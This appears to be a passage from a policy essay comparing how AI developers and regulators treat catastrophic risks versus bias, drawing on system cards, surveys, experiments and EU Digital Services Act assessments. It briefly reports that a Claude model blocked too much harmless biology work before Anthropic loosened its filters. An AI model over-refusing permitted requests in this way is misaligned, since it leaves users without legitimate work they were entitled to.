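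METR's early work inside Anthropic was about the speed of AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds refers to AI doubling the company's rate of progress for a sustained period. Mowshowitz reported that METR estimated AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. A day later, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

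An outside measurement had at least made the company's judgement easier to challenge. Someone with the same access could measure how much worse a model treats one group of applicants than another and publish the result next to any limit the company had set.

### Wider surveys of testing and research

Broader surveys from 2025 suggest that these two companies' cards are not unusual. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. They coded both sets for subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices, and also interviewed developers.

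They found that developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders tested for bias more widely and rigorously.

This division of labour makes some sense, because anyone with an ordinary account can test a model for bias, while tests for pathogen advice may require secrecy and a version of the model without safeguards. But outsiders usually find bias after a model is released, when employers may already be relying on it, and outsiders can't retrain it.

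Research papers show a similar shift. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They compared the work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems that appear in use, including bias, declined.

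Those categories do not match the division between present harms and catastrophic risks. Much alignment research is about getting a chatbot to follow instructions, which has little to do with mass casualties, and testing can cover bias. The study provides stronger evidence for a drop in companies' publishing on bias than for a shift of that effort to catastrophic risks.

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reported in 2024 that leading developers tested their models against different responsible-AI benchmarks. In 2025 it still described standardised evaluations as rare. A company can therefore choose a bias test that suits its model, and a customer comparing two models may find no test that was used on both.

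### Is it simply that catastrophes are worse?

The obvious reason for developers to put more effort into catastrophic risks than into bias is that catastrophic risks are more severe, and companies give this reason themselves. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for "the most serious, catastrophic risks". If a model might help someone kill thousands of people, its developer should put more effort into preventing that than into fixing a small bias found by a multiple-choice test.

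But severity does not explain the details very well. It seems unlikely to lead a company to give political slant and elections more space than discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and religion combined. It explains why biology should get more money, but not why bias should have no limit at all. Writing a limit and measuring whether a model exceeds it both take little effort.

### Laws and lawsuits

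Legal exposure explains more of how developers divide their effort. California's frontier law and the EU Code both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but neither clearly requires them to test for discrimination.

Harmful manipulation is a good test case because it resembles present harms in many ways but is on the Code's fixed list. Anthropic has a formal threshold for it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for the threshold's second tier in a simulated influence campaign, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's summary of the card that reports this result mentions no threshold for discrimination, which the Code's drafters had moved off the main list.

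Work on child safety also shows how much attention a present harm can get when an identifiable family sues the developer itself. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company announced parental controls within weeks. By September 2026 it was testing GPT-6 Astra on six subjects for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and it reported improvements on all six. It had also built age-specific rules into the model's training instead of relying only on filters. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for this work.

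Discrimination in hiring rarely has that effect on a model developer. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone which model it was built on. In the best-known American case, Mobley v. Workday, the defendant sells recruiting software, and the developer of an underlying model is one step further from the applicant.

But law cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frontier frameworks in 2023, before California had a frontier law or the EU had a Code. Their founders and staff had worried about catastrophic risks for years. The laws have mainly made it harder for companies to abandon work that some had begun voluntarily.

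### Ease of measurement

Bias is among the easiest AI risks to measure, since developers can test for it with thousands of matched applications. Yet they have largely left that testing to academics and concentrated on uncertain laboratory exercises for catastrophic risks. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a weak excuse for doing less on bias.

It may still explain some of the page counts. Anthropic needed seven kinds of evidence on biology because each was unreliable by itself. Gaps between groups are easy to measure, but people disagree about which gaps are unfair and about the formal fairness measures in NIST's Profile. A company that publishes a limit on one measure invites complaints that it chose the wrong one. The prospect of those complaints may discourage companies from publishing limits more than any technical obstacle does.

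### What customers want

Customers have pushed back against some of the safeguards for catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the model had been blocking too much harmless work. It still blocked research in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Customer demand alone would not have led Anthropic to create the original restrictions, but it clearly led the company to try to make them more precise.

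These safeguards also help a company sell its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its protections in biology and cybersecurity. Spending on biological filters therefore lets the company sell to more customers. Reducing a hiring gap from 5 percentage points to 2 does this only if employers ask for it, and few employers can judge a model's bias when developers don't report it in comparable terms.

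Political bias is an exception, because a large customer did ask. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. In October, OpenAI published a test of political slant with about 500 prompts, and Anthropic published its own in November. Anthropic said it had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have started that work, but it gave both companies a stronger reason to publish results.

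Anthropic was still reporting on political bias in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The summary describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, but gives no separate result for bias between groups of people. Developers can evidently test for one kind of bias in every release when governments and customers care about it.

### Has bias work moved into ordinary training?

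Developers might also publish less on bias because they now deal with it routinely, in the same training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A team that does this well would have little to report. Companies also retire tests their models have mastered. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because almost every recent model got nearly full marks.

This may well be true of crude stereotypes. But when OpenAI's models found several of its safety tests easy, it replaced them with harder ones, built from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. If bias work had followed the same course, developers should have replaced the easy bias tests with harder ones, such as asking models to rank applicants, summarise medical notes or answer benefits questions in different dialects. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting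 less on bias, but did not find that they had moved on to harder tests.

Readers cannot tell from the published evidence whether a company has quietly solved a problem or stopped looking at it. A developer could show which is true with little effort by reporting the gap between groups on a few realistic tasks with every release, even when the gap is close to zero.

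## Does one list dilute attention or win it for neglected risks?

The leading developers test for catastrophic risks more thoroughly than for bias and are more willing to act on the results, although governments have listed both together since 2023. Some people think a shared list spreads limited effort over too many risks, while others expect it to bring staff and money to risks that companies would otherwise neglect. Some also fear that a process broad enough to cover every risk won't bind anyone, while others hope that tools built for one risk will work on the rest.

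### Does every new entry take effort from the others?

The argument for dilution assumes that a company has a fixed number of people and weeks for safety work before a release, so each risk added to the list leaves less for the others. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reasoned roughly this way when it asked NIST to have companies start with the worst biological risks. People worried about present harms use the same reasoning against catastrophic risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

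The argument that one list dilutes attention rests on the doubtful premise that new concerns bring no new effort. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues instead that one worry about AI usually reinforces another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across the headlines.

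Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
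| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

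Only one result in the table favours the dilution argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this did not recur in the larger Study 3. The p-value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a small decline is still possible. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes worded the finding carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

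The experiments provide little evidence about companies, however, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a manager who assigns more staff to one has fewer left for the other. Participants also answered shortly after reading a few headlines, while companies divide their staff over years and in response to laws, customers and competitors.

Public concern can still influence companies through voters and legislators, and people worried about catastrophes may gain from talking about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners stress lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Those examples did not include discrimination, and the researchers work for organisations with an interest in mobilising the public, so the study offers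 modest support for the idea that concern about bias and concern about catastrophe reinforce each other.

### Does an entry bring a budget?

Supporters of a shared list argue that managers fund work they can justify to someone else. Staff can cite an official list as justification, so a listed risk should receive more funding than it otherwise would. MIRI relied on similar reasoning when it asked NIST for a thirteenth category, and so did the civil society groups that wanted discrimination back on the EU Code's main list.

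Experiments on how people divide resources give this argument some support. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, found that people who divide money, choices or probability among a fixed set of possibilities lean towards equal shares. The result therefore depends on how the possibilities are grouped, which psychologists call partition dependence. For example, someone who lists three ways an attack could happen, instead of one, may judge an attack more likely.

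In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) studied the effect by having people divide aid among families with different incomes. People tend to give more money to poor families when the form splits low incomes into four brackets and puts high incomes in one than when it does the opposite. The researchers note that the brackets strongly influence even people who are trying to allocate by need, and that the effect persisted when participants saw both sets of brackets.

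To see what this could mean for AI, suppose a company has $12 million to spend on the twelve risks in NIST's Profile. If it divides the money equally among the risks, each gets $1 million. It could also divide the money equally among the three groups in NIST's footnote (failures of the model, misuse and effects on society), then divide each group's $4 million equally among its risks. NIST put privacy in all three groups, so privacy would get three shares. The last column shows what would happen if NIST had split chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into four entries, as Johns Hopkins suggested, for a total of fifteen.

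| Risk | Twelve entries | Three groups | Fifteen entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | $1.00 million | $0.67 million | $3.20 million |
| Harmful bias | $1.00 million | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
| Data privacy | $1.00 million | $2.80 million | $0.80 million |
| Environmental impacts | $1.00 million | $1.33 million | $0.80 million |

Nothing about the risks has changed, yet spending on weapons varies almost fivefold.

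Real managers would not split a budget evenly, but even a weaker pull towards equal shares would change the allocation. If executives thought weapons deserved half of the $12 million and then moved halfway towards equal shares, weapons would get $3.5 million with twelve entries and $4.6 million with fifteen. Drafters who argue over whether to merge or split a category are therefore partly arguing about money, whether or not they realise it.

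The tendency to split a budget evenly across listed risks supports both the fear that one list dilutes attention and the hope that it wins attention for neglected risks. With twelve risks on the list, an even split takes money from a risk that deserves more than a twelfth of the budget and gives it to one that would otherwise have received less. Whether that is good depends on whether the company had its priorities right before it saw the list.

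There are limits to how far the experiments carry over. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found the effect in four studies, but in a fifth it was weaker among people with more relevant experience, which safety managers have a good deal of. In *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) accept that partition dependence is real but found that one of the original set-ups, which grouped options visually, did not reliably produce it.

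Developers don't seem to split their attention evenly either. Bias takes up about 1.5% of one of Anthropic's system cards. One possible explanation is that the company's own frontier framework influences a release more than any other list does, and it has no entry for bias. But the people who wrote that framework may have left bias out because they already considered it less urgent, in which case adding an entry would change less than the experiments suggest. Britain had long listed a pandemic as a risk but still didn't prepare adequately, and NIST has published little new on bias since listing it.

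### Does one process for every risk bind nobody?

Another objection is that even if a list attracts attention, the attention may not lead to anything. The premise is that a step required for every risk has to be general, so a company can complete it without changing its product. Hugging Face made a related complaint about the EU Code.

Shared steps do not have to be general. The EU Code uses one sequence of steps for all identified risks and still requires measurable tiers for weapons. The better question is why organisations so often settle for general steps when specific ones are available.

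*Institutionalized Organizations*, a classic paper by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), argues that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because outsiders expect them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. These procedures often get in the way of daily work, but dropping them would lose outside support. Managers therefore tend to keep them on paper and let staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

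They also described how managers do it. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't check it closely. They make goals vague; hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them. They avoid collecting data on results, and inspections become a ritual. None of this requires bad faith, since staff may believe in the procedure and work hard informally to make things come out well.

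Meyer and Rowan expected more inconsistency where different groups of outsiders make different demands, as civil-rights organisations and biosecurity specialists do of an AI company. They also observed that using accepted techniques displays responsibility and "avoids claims of negligence". Texas gives companies a legal defence for substantially complying with NIST's Profile, so a company has a reason to adopt it even if doing so changes nothing.

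Their prediction about measurement fits AI less well. They thought organisations could be held to results when outsiders can easily judge the product, as with cars, and that decoupling was likelier when outsiders can't, as with schools. AI companies have firm limits for weapons and vague ones for hiring bias, which is the opposite of what this predicts, since anyone can measure hiring bias. Whether outsiders can measure a harm evidently matters less than whether anyone with power over the company demands the measurement.

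### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a real-world test of using one process for unlike harms. Since 2023, it has required the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year, including illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, election interference and threats to public health and minors. They must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) sets out.

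Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA lists risk categories instead of giving a single definition. Platforms therefore have no phrase like "specific to" that they could use to exclude discrimination. This makes the DSA the closest available evidence on what would have happened if the EU Code had kept discrimination among its compulsory risks.

ECNL, a nonprofit that works on civic freedoms, reviewed the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). It found that platforms assessed rights risks less diligently than other risks, even though they had the same legal weight. Most of the first reports had no section on rights. By the third round every platform except YouTube had one, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content.

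TikTok gave all fundamental rights a single remaining risk rating of "medium", so a reader can't tell whether discrimination is a severe problem or a trivial one. X described three tiers of risk without saying what would put a risk in any of them. No platform covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter.

ECNL also found figures that the platforms had published elsewhere but not explained in their assessments. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 43% of the items it received complaints about, while claiming over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. Both of TikTok's figures could be correct, because people mostly appeal against decisions they think are wrong. If its software made 100 million decisions, 98% accuracy would leave 2 million errors, more than the 1.3 million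 items it reinstated. But a risk assessment is the obvious place to explain this and to report whether the errors affect speakers of some languages more than others.

An earlier review, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025), found further signs of decoupling. It observed that the first half of Google Search's report described general company programmes without making clear how they related to the law. X named heavy use of social media as a risk to mental health, but the remedy it offered was a ban on promoting suicide, which does not address heavy use. Across the reports, platforms paid more attention to harmful posts by users than to their own design choices, such as how they recommend posts.

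Campaign groups wrote both reviews and could judge only what platforms had published, which may leave out more careful work done in private. However, researchers outside campaign groups noticed a related problem. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) points out that regulators had not prescribed a method for these assessments, so the eight platforms it examined each reported risk differently, except for Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner.

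Outside auditors are more positive. KPMG (2026) found that the share of favourable audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second years, while the share of unfavourable ones fell from 11% to 6%. This is compatible with the criticism, because auditors check whether a platform has met its obligations, and an obligation to assess risks is fairly easy to meet when it sets no method or threshold.

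The same law and process applied to child safety as to other rights, but in July 2025 the European Commission also published separate guidelines on protecting minors, which gave companies something specific to compare themselves with. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added risks about children under 13 using the service and about criminals recruiting minors.

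Scott and Jahangir acknowledge that more specific reports don't prove that children are safer. Eurochild, which campaigns for children's rights, has found many assessments superficial and most safeguards generic. Pornhub's auditor judged it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and the company still refused to introduce age verification across its site.

The European Commission has shown that it can punish a generic risk assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, partly because Temu had relied too heavily on general information about online shopping when assessing its own risks, as Chris (2026) reported in *EU verhängt 200-Millionen-Euro-Strafe gegen Temu*. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu then had to promise an analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics"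 for judging its safeguards. The Commission has also preliminarily found the safeguards themselves inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

So a shared process can lead to real demands once a regulator enforces it. But enforcement has favoured some risks over others. The Temu fine and a €550 million fine for AliExpress were both for illegal products, not discrimination. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes children's safety and addictive design as the main lessons of that period.

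### Can the same tools serve both kinds of harm?

The most optimistic argument for combining the risks is that a company can build tools to manage one kind and use them for the other at little extra cost. A single model can cause both kinds of harm, and the same company has to test it, document it and respond when something goes wrong. CDT made this argument about the US misuse draft in 2025.

The saving on bias testing could be large. Suppose software for running and grading tests costs $2 million and the bias tests themselves cost another $500,000. A company starting from nothing would pay $2.5 million to test for bias, but one that had already built the software for biology tests would pay only $500,000.

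The leading developers have that software but still publish few realistic tests for bias, so cost probably isn't stopping them. Some tools, such as uplift studies, also don't transfer to bias testing.

Incident reporting transfers better between the two kinds of harm, provided the definition of an incident covers both. The EU Code's definition does, but California's omits discrimination, so a developer there could have an excellent reporting system and never use it to report a biased hiring model.

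Even if it saves no money, a shared process can expose conflicts between safeguards and fair treatment, such as a biology filter that blocks more harmless questions in Spanish than in English. The DSA requires platforms to consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights. ECNL found that platforms increasingly admitted such conflicts, for example when automated removal of illegal posts also removes lawful ones, but that none of the reports analysed them rigorously, so nobody seems to have gained much from this benefit yet.

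### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the main cases. It leaves out the International AI Safety Report, which places no duties on anyone.

| Case | What is listed? | What specific duty follows? | Who tests, and how? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Profile | Bias and weapons | None; voluntary | Companies; named tests for bias, none for weapons | Halting plans suggested for weapons, not bias |
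| EU Code of Practice | Weapons and loss of control always; discrimination in an open search | Full assessment of every identified risk | Developers, usually with independent evaluators | Yes, for any identified risk |
| G7 code | Bias and weapons | "Devote attention" as appropriate | Each company decides | No threshold |
| China's framework | Bias, weapons and loss of control | None directly; later standards may bind | Companies, with outside checks proposed | Emergency controls suggested for loss of control |
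| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | Publish a framework and follow it | Developers, who publish summaries | Only if the company's framework promises it |
| Colorado's law from 2027 | Automated decisions, including discrimination | Notices, explanations and human review | No test required | No |
| British risk documents | Bias as part of a chronic risk; CBRN attacks as acute | Departments plan for acute risks | Officials score acute risks; experts challenge them | No release decision |
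| Anthropic's policies | Catastrophic risks in one policy, discrimination in another | Safeguards at set capability thresholds | Specialists and outside groups on biology; one published test on bias | Possible for catastrophic risks; no limit for bias |
| Digital Services Act | Rights, illegal content, elections, health and minors | Yearly assessment and safeguards | Platforms, then outside auditors | No published thresholds; fines possible |

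Four features might explain why some entries carry real duties. One is that the entry is mandatory, which seems necessary when a company would rather not examine a risk, since the EU Code lets a developer drop discrimination before any testing begins. But it isn't enough, because the DSA requires platforms to assess risks to rights, and they still assessed them in little depth.

Having a separate threshold for each risk is most strongly associated with action. Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but none of the cases has an equivalent threshold for bias. The DSA reports also lack thresholds, which is one reason outsiders can't tell whether a "medium" risk is cause for concern.

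The effect of naming an owner for a risk is harder to assess. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who must approve relevant releases and no equivalent for discrimination, which fits the idea that ownership matters. But Britain's pandemic risk had an owner too. An owner probably helps mainly when that person can also delay a release.

Outside review has worked best when somebody had to respond to it. OpenAI changed a model within weeks of SecureBio's findings, while Pornhub failed two audits and kept its policy. Review worked in Temu's case because the Commission could fine the company.

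These patterns can't support a strong causal claim. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and there are only nine cases, several of which overlap. Anthropic, for example, is subject to California's law, has signed the EU Code and wrote its own policy before either existed. The features also tend to appear together, because a company or government that is seriously worried about a risk will list it, set a threshold, appoint an owner and invite reviewers. That worry could cause both the features and the action.

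The child-safety guidelines are better evidence than any comparison between rows, because the platforms and the law stayed the same while platforms received specific instructions on one kind of risk. Companies' reports then became more specific about minors. But public pressure over children online was growing at the same time and might have caused some of the change. The AI Office could run a cleaner test by publishing equally specific guidance on discrimination, which has drawn less public pressure, and seeing whether developers' Model Reports change.
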